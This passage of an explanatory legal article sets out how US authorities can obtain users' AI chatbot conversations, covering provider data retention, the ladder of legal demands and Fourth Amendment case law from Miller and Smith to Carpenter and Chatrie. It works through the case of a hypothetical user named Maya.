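# Government access to people's conversations with AI assistants

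## What AI companies store and how governments can demand it

Privacy law and criminal procedure govern when police, prosecutors or intelligence agencies may obtain what someone typed to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Governments can seek these conversations because the companies that run the assistants, known as providers, store users' prompts and the assistants' replies in chat logs. Investigators in the United States have sought or used chat logs in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research agency. In a prosecution over the Los Angeles fires, for instance, the government cited the defendant's question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault when a cigarette starts a fire.

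Sometimes investigators need nothing from the provider. In the vandalism case, police seized the suspect's phone, the suspect gave them the passcode and agreed to a search, and the ChatGPT conversations were on the phone. The harder legal problems concern the company's copy.

### One conversation, from typing to storage

Maya, a hypothetical ChatGPT user in Ohio, wakes at 1:40 a.m. with a racing heart. Earlier that evening she took two of a friend's prescription pills. She opens ChatGPT on her phone, types what she took and how she feels, uploads a photo of the pill bottle and asks whether she needs to go to the hospital. ChatGPT answers, she asks two more questions, and she goes back to sleep.

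The exchange leaves two kinds of data. Content data is Maya's prompts, her photo and the replies. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, defines it in its reports on government requests as the text or files that go into or come out of its services. Non-content data is everything the company knows about the account and its use. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects Maya's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. For each visit, it also collects her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), the date and time, her browser and device, and her general location, which it works out from the IP address.

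The law requires different kinds of demand for content and non-content data, though the line between them is less clear than the names suggest. Without seeing any of the conversation, an investigator could learn that Maya was awake and online at 1:40 a.m., and perhaps that she was using her friend's internet connection. OpenAI also records the types of content a user views or engages with, which comes close to describing the chat. Content can include much more than a transcript. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects chat summaries, "personalised insights", a record of the model's thinking steps, and information from other services used with Gemini, such as Search or YouTube history.

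### Who may read it

People as well as software may read Maya's chat. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors open user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide requested support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. OpenAI logs each access. Google has human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats, and it disconnects the chats from users' accounts before contractors receive them.

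Disconnecting an account does not remove names from the conversation, such as the friend's name on the pharmacy label in Maya's photo. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. OpenAI and Google both warn users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. A court deciding whether Maya could expect privacy may consider these warnings.

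*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which cites the reporting on Meta's contractors, examines how the industry handles users' chats. The researchers read and hand-coded 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from the chats first. The terms are spread across many documents, and the researchers needed six for OpenAI alone. The study covers only what the companies disclose, so practices their policies don't mention remain unknown.

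### How long it lasts

The providers differ most on retention. The comparison below covers the current terms for personal accounts in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's privacy notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Google, for Gemini | Anthropic, for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user does nothing | Stays until the user deletes it | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Stays in the user's history; if the user allows training, a de-identified copy for up to 5 years |
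| The user deletes the chat | Off the company's systems within 30 days | Goes, unless a human reviewer has seen it | Off the company's storage systems within 30 days |
| Main exception | Longer where security or legal duties require it | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years | Chats that safety systems flag: up to 2 years, with safety scores for up to 7 |

So if Maya forgets about the conversation, it will still be in her ChatGPT account years later. King and colleagues list OpenAI, Amazon and Meta as the companies that keep chats indefinitely. They also concluded that all six companies appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

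Suppose instead that she deletes the chat the next morning. It disappears from her screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The photo may remain, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately, and deleting a chat doesn't delete them. If OpenAI has already removed the identifying details from the conversation and unlinked it from her account, it keeps that version too. A court can also prevent deletion. In 2025, a judge in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI still holds some user data from April to September of that year.

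Maya could have chosen a temporary chat before she started typing. Temporary chats don't appear in her history, and OpenAI does not train on them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps its version of temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. Using a temporary chat shortens the period in which a government could obtain the conversation from the company.

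More would change if Maya's account belonged to her employer. Providers do not train on business customers' chats by default, but the employer gains access. OpenAI lets the administrators of a business account see its users' content, and Google lets administrators decide whether conversations are kept for three months, 18 months, three years or indefinitely. Some organisations have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. Since 9 June 2026, however, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic has kept for 30 days everything that passes through its most capable models, even for these customers, because some kinds of misuse only become visible across many requests. When an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally asks it to approach the customer first, so the police might go to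 Maya's employer.

### The ladder of demands

Now suppose a detective is investigating Maya's friend for selling pills and wants to see what Maya wrote. The main federal law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when communications and cloud companies may disclose customer data. Whether the Act covers AI assistants is disputed, but OpenAI and Anthropic follow its framework when they handle government requests. The demands below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

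Any government agency can send a provider a preservation request, without a judge and without showing grounds for suspicion. The provider then sets aside a copy of the account's data, but doesn't hand it over, while the agency seeks the legal authority to obtain it. OpenAI keeps the copy for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks (OpenAI, 2026). If Maya has deleted her chat and the 30-day deletion period hasn't ended, a preservation request may determine whether anything remains for the detective to demand.

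A subpoena is a demand for records that usually reaches the company without a judge's review. A grand jury subpoena is issued in the name of the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious charges, though in practice a prosecutor prepares it. An administrative subpoena comes from an agency that a statute has authorized to issue one, such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. For both, the records need only be relevant to a legitimate investigation, and a company that objects must ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. Under the U.S. Code, the government can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's session times, length of service, network address and means of payment, including a card or bank account number, without notifying the customer. OpenAI commits to notifying the user before it discloses anything, except in emergencies or where the law forbids it. With a subpoena,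 the detective would get Maya's name, her card number and the time of her 1:40 a.m. login, but nothing she typed.

For fuller non-content records, the government can ask a judge for an order under section 2703(d) of the Act. It must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard is lower than probable cause, according to the conference slides *Section 2703(d) Court Orders*. The order could give the detective detailed logs of when Maya used the service and from which devices. Police once used such an order to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, but the Supreme Court held in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that they had needed a warrant.

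A judge issues a warrant based on sworn facts that establish probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The detective might swear, for example, that the friend admitted giving Maya the pills and said that she had asked ChatGPT about them that night. The Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches and seizures, also requires particularity, meaning that the warrant must describe specifically what the police may search and take. This is meant to prevent general warrants, which leave officers free to rummage. A warrant for a chat log must name the account, the kinds of data and the dates, and OpenAI will not process a demand without them.

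The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the content of messages stored for 180 days or less. The policies of OpenAI and Microsoft ask for a warrant or its equivalent for any content, no matter how long it has been stored. Content is therefore harder to get than other data, which may partly explain why OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and 620 non-content requests for the first half of 2026.

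Police can skip all of this by making an emergency request. If Maya's sister told the police that Maya had talked of taking the whole bottle and was not answering her phone, an officer could ask OpenAI for the chat without going to court. The officer must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process and show how the data would help. OpenAI may then disclose content as well as account details if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. It may also refuse, because the request is not legally binding. The U.S. Code requires the Justice Department to report to Congress how many accounts it received data from in this way and, where it closed the investigation without charges, the basis for the disclosure.

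In intelligence investigations, the FBI can issue a national security letter, a demand for information that doesn't need a judge's approval. A senior official must certify that the information is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and the letter can obtain limited information about who a user is. To read content, the government can go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Outsiders can learn little about how often the government uses these powers to get chat logs, because companies are allowed to publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025.

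### The constitutional question underneath

The Fourth Amendment is harder to change than a statute or a company's policy, and it requires a warrant for most searches. Whether the government needs a warrant to obtain a chat log from a provider therefore depends largely on whether doing so counts as a "search". The test comes from Katz v. United States (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth where Charles Katz was placing bets. The government argued that this was not a search because the device never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion set out the two conditions courts have used since: the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

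Under the third-party doctrine, however, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in the 1970s in United States v. Miller, which concerned bank records, and Smith v. Maryland, which concerned dialled telephone numbers.

In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal court decision on whether the doctrine reaches chatbot histories. People disagree about what Maya was doing when she typed her question. Some think she was giving a company information for its files, as a bank customer does, so a subpoena should be enough. Others think she was writing something private that was merely stored on a company's computers, so the police need a warrant. A third group compares her question to a library book and wants it to have the confidentiality that state laws give to borrowing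 records. A fourth compares it to a talk with a doctor or lawyer and would keep it out of evidence altogether. A fifth is concerned with users whose messages point to violence, and asks why the company should wait for a demand before calling the police.

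## The view that chat logs are business records

On the business-records view, Maya was giving OpenAI information for its files, so her chat log belongs to OpenAI, as a ledger belongs to a bank, and the detective can subpoena it. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) describes this as the argument the government relies on most when it seeks chat logs. The argument rests on *Miller* and *Smith*.

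### The whiskey distiller's bank and the caller's telephone

In January 1973 a fire broke out in a Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller rented, and firefighters found a large distillery and untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents served grand jury subpoenas on the two banks where Miller had accounts. The banks turned over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the agents had in effect seized his private papers.

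The Supreme Court ruled against him in United States v. Miller (1976). It held that the papers were the banks' own business records and that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that anyone who reveals his affairs to another person takes the risk that the person will pass them to the government, even if he reveals them for a limited purpose and trusts the person to keep them confidential. So it would not help Maya that she had trusted OpenAI.

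Smith v. Maryland (1979) began with a robbery in Baltimore. The victim, Patricia McDonough, started getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police traced a car she had seen to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line but not what anyone says. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's.

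The Court held that this was not a search. Telephone users know that the company needs the number to connect the call and that it keeps records for billing, so Smith had assumed the risk that it would tell the police. The Court gave no weight to the fact that a machine handled the number, because it regarded the switching equipment as the modern counterpart of the operator who once connected calls by hand. This reasoning matters for chatbots because a user might otherwise argue that no human at OpenAI ever saw her question.

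### Orin Kerr's defence

Many scholars dislike the third-party doctrine. Its best-known defender is Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, who gave two reasons for it in a 2009 article, *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine*. One is that the doctrine keeps the rules the same whatever technology a criminal uses. Before the telephone, two people planning a crime usually had to leave home and meet, and police could watch them in the street without a warrant. The telephone let them plan it from their living rooms. Kerr argued that if the Fourth Amendment covered the phone company's records of the call, criminals could hide the public part of their crimes just by using a company's services. A similar argument can be made for chat logs, because someone who once had to ask a locksmith how to open a particular safe, and so created a witness, can now ask a chatbot at home.

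Kerr's other reason is that police need to know in advance whether they need a warrant. Under the doctrine, an officer only has to ask who holds the information. Without the doctrine, the officer might have to find out how a record was created and what the customer expected when she handed over each item in it.

Kerr took a narrower position in the Supreme Court's latest case on the doctrine than this might suggest. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres at the time, using Location History, an optional feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. One of the phones belonged to Okello Chatrie. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining his records was a search.

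Kerr had urged the Court to find that it was not, in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026). But he wrote that someone who stores emails or files online ordinarily keeps Fourth Amendment rights in them, just as she would in the contents of a rented locker. He called such storage a "virtual private locker". The test is whether users control what is stored, as the renter of a locker does. Location History probably failed that test. Users could turn it on or off, view their records and delete some of them, but Google generated the records. Users could not store anything else there, and as Kerr understood the evidence, they could not change where the records placed their phones.

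If the records were not in a locker, the question was whether Chatrie had sent them to Google. Kerr relied on Ex parte Jackson, an 1878 decision that protected sealed letters in the mail but not newspapers and pamphlets left open to inspection. He argued that Miller and Smith apply the same principle, that people have no Fourth Amendment rights in what they knowingly expose to someone else. He accepted that Carpenter, the 2018 ruling on phone location records, had created an exception. But he read it as protecting people who could not take part in modern society without being watched all the time, and nobody had to turn on Location History.

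### The dissents in Chatrie

Justice Samuel Alito went further than Kerr, though no other justice joined the most sweeping part of his dissent. He argued that for the first century of the country's history, the Fourth Amendment protected only the physical security of people and their property, and an order to produce documents was not a search. He imagined Chatrie taking road trips and hiring a travel agency to suggest places to visit. In exchange, the agency could keep a detailed chronicle of his travels and use it to develop its business. In Alito's view, Chatrie would have no grounds to object if a grand jury subpoenaed the chronicle. An AI company is in almost the same position, since it gives advice, keeps what the customer said and uses it to improve the product.

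Alito also denied that the police had taken anything of Chatrie's. He reasoned that Google had used its files to produce a spreadsheet showing where phones had been, and that nobody owns the facts about his own movements. If Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, Alito wrote, the police could still have asked a proofreader whether he was at the credit union. This argument helps the government less with chat logs, because a detective who demands Maya's conversation wants the conversation itself rather than facts drawn from it.

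Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of the dissent that rely on Miller. In those parts Alito argued that Google, like Miller's banks, was no "neutral custodian" of its customer's information, because it could use his location for advertising and told users that it could share the data with law enforcement. He argued that Chatrie assumed the risk by giving Google the information on those terms. In his view, Carpenter did not protect Chatrie because the police obtained only two hours of data, centred on a public place, and most Google account holders managed without the feature.

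A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, had accepted much the same argument in 2024. It stressed that Location History was off by default and that users saw an explanation before they turned it on. Kerr called this the correct analysis in *Accessing Google Location History Records Is Not a Search*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But he disagreed with the government about whether the amount of data should matter. In his brief, he asked whether police could avoid a warrant requirement for a week of records by requesting six days and 23 hours, then doing it again. He thought courts could not answer such questions consistently. If he is right, a single question to a chatbot should get the same treatment as three years of questions.

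The majority rejected the voluntary-sharing argument, holding that people do not give up their privacy just by doing ordinary things on their phones. Only Alito and Barrett accepted it. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent that said the Court should not have taken the case. Barrett's own one-paragraph dissent accepts Carpenter and concerns "data about his public movements", so it gives little indication of how she would treat a question typed in private to an AI assistant.

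Defenders of the business-records view can still point out that the majority did not overrule Miller or Smith, and that its holding concerned location. Alito wrote that Google search histories, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine". No other justice joined that passage, and Alito himself doubted that the holding would stay limited to location. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but would discard the doctrine, asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial".

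### Commonwealth v. Kurtz

The case on the government's side that is closest to chat logs involved Google searches. Police in Pennsylvania were investigating a sexual assault and had no suspect. They thought the attacker might have looked up the victim's name or address beforehand, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify anyone who had. Google reported that someone at one IP address had searched for the woman's address twice, a few hours before the attack. Police traced the IP address to the home of John Edward Kurtz, and his DNA matched.

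Kurtz argued that the warrant lacked probable cause. The government replied that it had not needed a warrant, because people have no Fourth Amendment rights in their search terms. In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction, but only three of its seven justices adopted the government's argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), another post by Kerr, describes the split. Justice David Wecht wrote for the three. Justice Sallie Mundy agreed with them on privacy in her concurrence in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025), but thought the court did not need to decide the point because the police had shown probable cause. Chief Justice Debra Todd also relied on probable cause.

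Wecht reasoned that a phone creates location records whether its owner likes it or not, but a person chooses to type words into a search engine and press Enter. She could telephone a restaurant instead of booking online, read about dinosaurs in a library, or hide her browsing history. She also knows that websites collect and sell data, he argued, because she sees advertisements for whatever she looked up the day before. And Google disclosed in its privacy terms that it would store her searches and could give them to the police.

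Justice Christine Donohue's dissent (2025) rested mainly on the state constitution, but she also doubted Wecht's reading of Carpenter. She pointed out that Google handled 85 to 90 per cent of searches, making it as much a part of daily life as the phone.

Chatrie undermined Kurtz's reasoning about choice without overruling the case. Wecht thought the user could have chosen not to log on. The Chatrie majority refused to examine phone use app by app, because nearly everything people do on a phone requires them to opt in to something. The day after Chatrie, the Supreme Court vacated two other rulings, from the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals and the 11th Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider, as Mealey's reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). Both cases involved location data. A court could still follow Wecht by confining Chatrie to location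 data, as Alito did, but it would not have to, because Wecht's opinion won only three of seven votes and does not bind even Pennsylvania's lower courts on this point.

### Applying the argument to Maya

Each part of the argument applies to Maya's conversation. She accepted terms that allow staff access and legal disclosure, and OpenAI warned her about reviewers. She also did not need ChatGPT, because she could have phoned a poison helpline or driven to a hospital.

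OpenAI also had to process every word Maya typed. A telephone company can carry a call without processing what is said, but an AI assistant can't answer a question without processing it. Defenders of the third-party doctrine would therefore treat Maya's words like the digits dialled in Smith v. Maryland, as information the company needs to provide its service.

The strongest version of the view, it seems to me, is that Maya's message was going only to the AI provider, whereas an email provider carries messages to someone else.

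OpenAI received Maya's question. If she had texted it to her sister instead, police could have subpoenaed the sister for the text, and Maya would have had no Fourth Amendment objection. In Hoffa v. United States (1966), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had said in front of an associate who was reporting to federal agents, because the Constitution did not protect Hoffa's mistaken belief that the man would keep quiet.

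### What Miller and Smith leave out

Neither Miller nor Smith concerned a person's written thoughts. In Miller the Court said that cheques were not confidential communications but instruments for use in commercial transactions. In Smith it distinguished the pen register from the listening device in Katz, the phone booth case, because a pen register does not pick up the contents of a call. The police learned from the records whom Miller paid and whom Smith rang, whereas from Maya's chat they would learn what she took, how she felt and what she was afraid of.

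Smith also undercuts the idea that information loses protection just because a company handles it. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in his dissent that the telephone company's equipment carries the conversation as well as the number, and could record it. Yet Katz protects the conversation. If handling alone removed protection, callers would have no more privacy in their words than in the numbers they dial.

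Defenders answer the point about content by arguing that bank records can be as revealing as a diary, yet Miller leaves them unprotected. Alito borrowed a list of examples from an earlier dissent: a person's payments can show which political and religious groups she supports, and whether she has visited a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. They conclude that sensitivity cannot be what separates protected records from unprotected ones. This is a fair criticism of any test based on how intimate the information is, but a weaker criticism of a rule that protects the substance of what people write, however dull, and leaves transaction records to Miller.

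Hoffa is a better answer, because it concerned the substance of what someone said, but it works only if OpenAI resembles Hoffa's associate. Maya did not confide in any employee, and most likely none will ever read her message, but she was not storing a finished document either. Kerr's test of control gives a mixed result. She chose the words, uploaded the photo, and can reread or delete the conversation, which makes it more like a locker than Location History was. But OpenAI wrote half of it and may use the whole for its own purposes. In a debate about the Stored Communications Act, the surveillance lawyers Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even with no second person involved, according to Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre. Their argument is about the statute, but it is a reason not to treat a prompt as mere account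 data.

The terms of service are a weak basis for the business-records view. Wecht relied on Google's notice that it would give data to the police in response to an enforceable search warrant, but that notice suggests to users that the police need a warrant, which undercuts the claim that they don't. OpenAI's policy has the same problem, since it also asks for a warrant before releasing content. Wecht replied that the standards a company sets for itself are irrelevant, and that only the user's knowledge that it collects the information matters. The Colorado Supreme Court used Google's terms to reach the opposite result in People v. Seymour (2023). Kerr thinks both courts were wrong to rely on the terms, because a private contract can neither create Fourth Amendment rights nor take them away. If he is right, the business-records view can't be based on the terms.

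Kerr is also less enthusiastic about the view that chat logs are business records than its supporters might like. He described the question in Kurtz, whether the Constitution protects search terms, as a close one that could go either way, and Maya typed much more than a search term.

The remaining answer is that legislatures can add any protection the Constitution doesn't provide. Alito argued that they have the primary responsibility for regulating new investigative methods, and Congress has added protections before. It gave bank customers some protection in 1978, two years after Miller, and in 1986 it required police to get a court order before using a pen register. If the Stored Communications Act, also passed in 1986, covers chatbots, the detective will need a warrant for a recent conversation like Maya's even if Alito is right about the Constitution. If it doesn't, her only protection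 under this view is OpenAI's policy of asking for a warrant, and a judge who accepts the view could order the company to comply with a subpoena anyway.

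## The view that police need a warrant

On this view the chat log belongs to Maya, as a diary in a rented locker would, and the detective may read it only after persuading a judge that it probably contains evidence of a crime. Supporters rely on four court decisions about emails, phones, cell-tower records and Google's location data, none of which involved a chatbot. The email decision protects what people write, but the emails in that case were messages to other people. The protection in the latest location decision doesn't depend on another person being involved, but that case concerned where a man went, not what he wrote. A warrant rule for chat logs has to combine the reasoning of both decisions.

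### Emails and phones

While investigating Steven Warshak, who ran an Ohio company that sold a herbal supplement, for fraud, federal agents obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, NuVox. They used a subpoena and a court order, neither of which required probable cause. In United States v. Warshak (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that they had needed a warrant. As Suarez and Mieczkowski summarise the ruling, customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the emails a commercial provider holds for them, and the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government read those emails without a warrant.

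The judges compared email with letters and phone calls. Police can't make the post office open a sealed letter without a warrant, and the judges saw no reason to treat an email provider differently. NuVox was able to open its customers' email, and its terms allowed this in some circumstances, but the judges said customers could still expect privacy, just as hotel guests do even though maids come in to change the towels. They said Miller, the bank records case, was different, partly because a bank uses the information on a cheque in its own business, whereas NuVox was an intermediary.

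Maya lives in Ohio, so a federal judge there would have to follow Warshak in a case about her email. Ohio's state judges would not, because only the U.S. Supreme Court can bind them on the meaning of the federal Constitution. Warshak is also harder to apply to a chat log. Suarez and Mieczkowski correctly argue that a prompt is content in the same sense as Warshak's emails, since the user composed it and entrusted it to a provider. But they leave out the part of the court's reasoning that depended on NuVox passing messages along, and Maya's message went no further than the provider.

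Four years later, the Supreme Court ruled on phone searches in Riley v. California (2014). Police in San Diego had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration, found guns in his car and looked through his phone without a warrant. Officers don't need a warrant to search what an arrested person is carrying, including a handbag, but the Court unanimously refused to extend that rule to phones because of the "vast quantities of personal information" on them. One of its examples was a search history showing that the owner was worried about the symptoms of a disease. The justices also said that users often don't know whether their information is on the phone or on a company's server, and that it usually makes little difference to them.

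Under Riley, police who arrested Maya would need a warrant to look through ChatGPT on her phone, unless she consented, as the suspect in the vandalism case did, or there was an emergency. Riley does not settle what they need to get OpenAI's copy of the conversation, but it makes the business-records view look odd. Under that view, police would need a warrant to read the conversation on Maya's phone but only a subpoena to get the same words from OpenAI.

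### Carpenter's two reasons

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and obtained his cell-site records without a warrant. These records log the towers a phone connects to, and so show roughly where it was. One wireless carrier supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day. A court ordered a second carrier to supply seven days. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

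The government mainly argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Carpenter had shared his location with his carriers, as Miller had shared his cheques with his banks. The Court rejected this for two reasons. First, the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers. A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and police can use the carrier's log to reconstruct those movements years later. Second, Carpenter had not really shared his location, because people need a phone to take part in modern life and the phone generates the records if the owner simply carries it and leaves it on.

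The Court called its decision narrow, and many lower courts read it that way, as *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) notes. Under that reading, the decision did little to protect chatbot conversations. A conversation with ChatGPT may reveal as much as a week of someone's movements, but users have to type their prompts, while phones send location data automatically. Justice Wecht drew this distinction in *Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania case about Google searches.

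### Two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements

*Chatrie* weakened that distinction. The police had obtained Chatrie's records from Google in three stages. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 users who had been near the credit union within half an hour of the robbery. The officers chose nine of them and received two hours of their location data, both inside and outside the area. They then chose three and learned their names. Chatrie had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential part of town immediately afterwards.

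The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and that the amount of information had never been the test. The Court had treated pointing a thermal imager at a house as a search although the device detected only heat, and the agents in Katz had recorded just 18 minutes of calls. A two-hour limit also does little to restrain the police when they can pick any two hours from a complete record of someone's movements. The government conceded that following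 a person into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this undermined its argument, because officers can't know what a search will turn up before they make it.

She also asked how an allowance without a warrant would work. If it were six hours, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Kerr had raised much the same problem and concluded that police needed no warrant for any of it, whereas Kagan concluded that they needed one from the first minute.

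On the third-party doctrine, Kagan applied Carpenter's two reasons again. Location History was more revealing than cell-site records, since it placed a phone within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. And users had not "truly shared" it, in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. The government noted that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the feature on. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She also asked what percentage would make a feature unavoidable, and whether users would lose their rights if the feature became less popular. Sending an email or adding a calendar entry is also a deliberate act that leaves private material on a company's servers.

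Kagan also argued for protecting Location History because people used it themselves, and this reason may matter most for chatbots. Hardly anyone knows that cell-site records exist, but people looked at their Location History to remember a restaurant or the date they last visited a friend, and they could edit it. She called it a personal journal and compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

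This fills the gap in Warshak. Location History, like a calendar entry, wasn't a message to anyone. Google was the only company that received it, and Google used it, but still could not give it to the police in response to a subpoena alone. If that is right, it should not matter that Maya's question went only to OpenAI.

### What the justices left open

The holding covers only cell-phone location information. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the reasoning extends to chat logs, but they warn other lawyers that a brief relying on Chatrie alone will fail because the decision doesn't establish a privacy interest in the words of a prompt. They would cite Warshak to establish that interest and Chatrie to answer the claim that the user gave it up by sharing the prompt with the AI company.

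The reasoning also has a weak point, which the privacy scholar Daniel Solove identified on the blog TeachPrivacy (2026). Kagan relied on phones being an indispensable part of daily life, but so were bank accounts and telephones in the 1970s, and the Court has not overruled Miller or Smith. To distinguish Chatrie from those cases, a judge will therefore have to put more weight on how revealing the records are, or on whether people regard them as their own. Either test would support a warrant requirement for chat logs better than a test of necessity, since many people still manage without a chatbot.

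Even for location data, the majority did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was good enough. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, along with whether the evidence is admissible anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. It also kept the usual exception for emergencies, so OpenAI could still give the police Maya's chat without a warrant if they had good reason to think she was dying.

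Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would also have held that at least the second and third stages of the search were unconstitutional. The warrant let the officers choose, without any criteria, whose movements to examine more closely and whose names to learn. They first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. For three of the nine they settled on, the records showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

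Jackson's concern applies equally when police already know whose account they want. A warrant for everything in Maya's ChatGPT account could give the detective three years of questions about her work, health and relationships, and let him decide which of them concerned the pills. If a judge limited the warrant to messages about the drugs from the night in question, the detective would no longer make that decision.

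### Justice Gorsuch's property route

Gorsuch would discard both the reasonable-expectation test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether most Americans think they have no privacy in the information their doctors, pharmacists and technology companies hold about them. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and he would ask only whether the government searched one of those things. He found that "effects" meant almost any personal property at the time of the founding.

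Google's agreement called Chatrie's data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to protect it against unauthorised access. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of such rights, and Gorsuch thought Chatrie had enough of them, including the right to keep others out. He also relied on state law, since Virginia, where the robbery took place, and Texas both define computer data as property in their criminal codes. Google's right to use the data did not change his mind, because a tenant has Fourth Amendment rights in a home that someone else owns, and a driver who gives his keys to a valet still owns the car.

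Finally, he asked whether there had been a search. He took "search" to mean looking through something in order to find something, and held that the government conducts a search when it compels a company to do the looking.

The majority was unpersuaded, since the Court has relied on expectations of privacy for some 60 years, but Kagan accepted that property law helps to show which expectations are reasonable. Gorsuch noted that her list of things a user regards as his own sounded a lot like a list of Fourth Amendment "effects". *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, supports his approach and argues that the Fourth Amendment covers data held by a company if changes in technology and contracts have turned it into someone's papers and effects. Solove is more doubtful that people have the property rights Gorsuch assumes.

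In a case about chat logs, Gorsuch could supply the fifth vote for requiring a warrant if one of Kagan's four colleagues in the majority thought that words typed to a chatbot were different from location data.

### Maya's evening under both tests

Suppose the detective subpoenas OpenAI for only the conversation that began at 1:40 a.m., which consists of three questions from Maya, three replies and a photograph of a pill bottle. OpenAI refuses, and a judge has to decide whether the detective needs a warrant.

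The argument for a warrant starts with the majority's approach, which considers how revealing the records are. The government argued in Chatrie that one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. Maya's conversation does, because she wrote the reason down. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a commentary the law firm Perkins Coie published before the ruling, quotes panellists who argued under Carpenter that users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot conversations because those conversations are sensitive and comprehensive.

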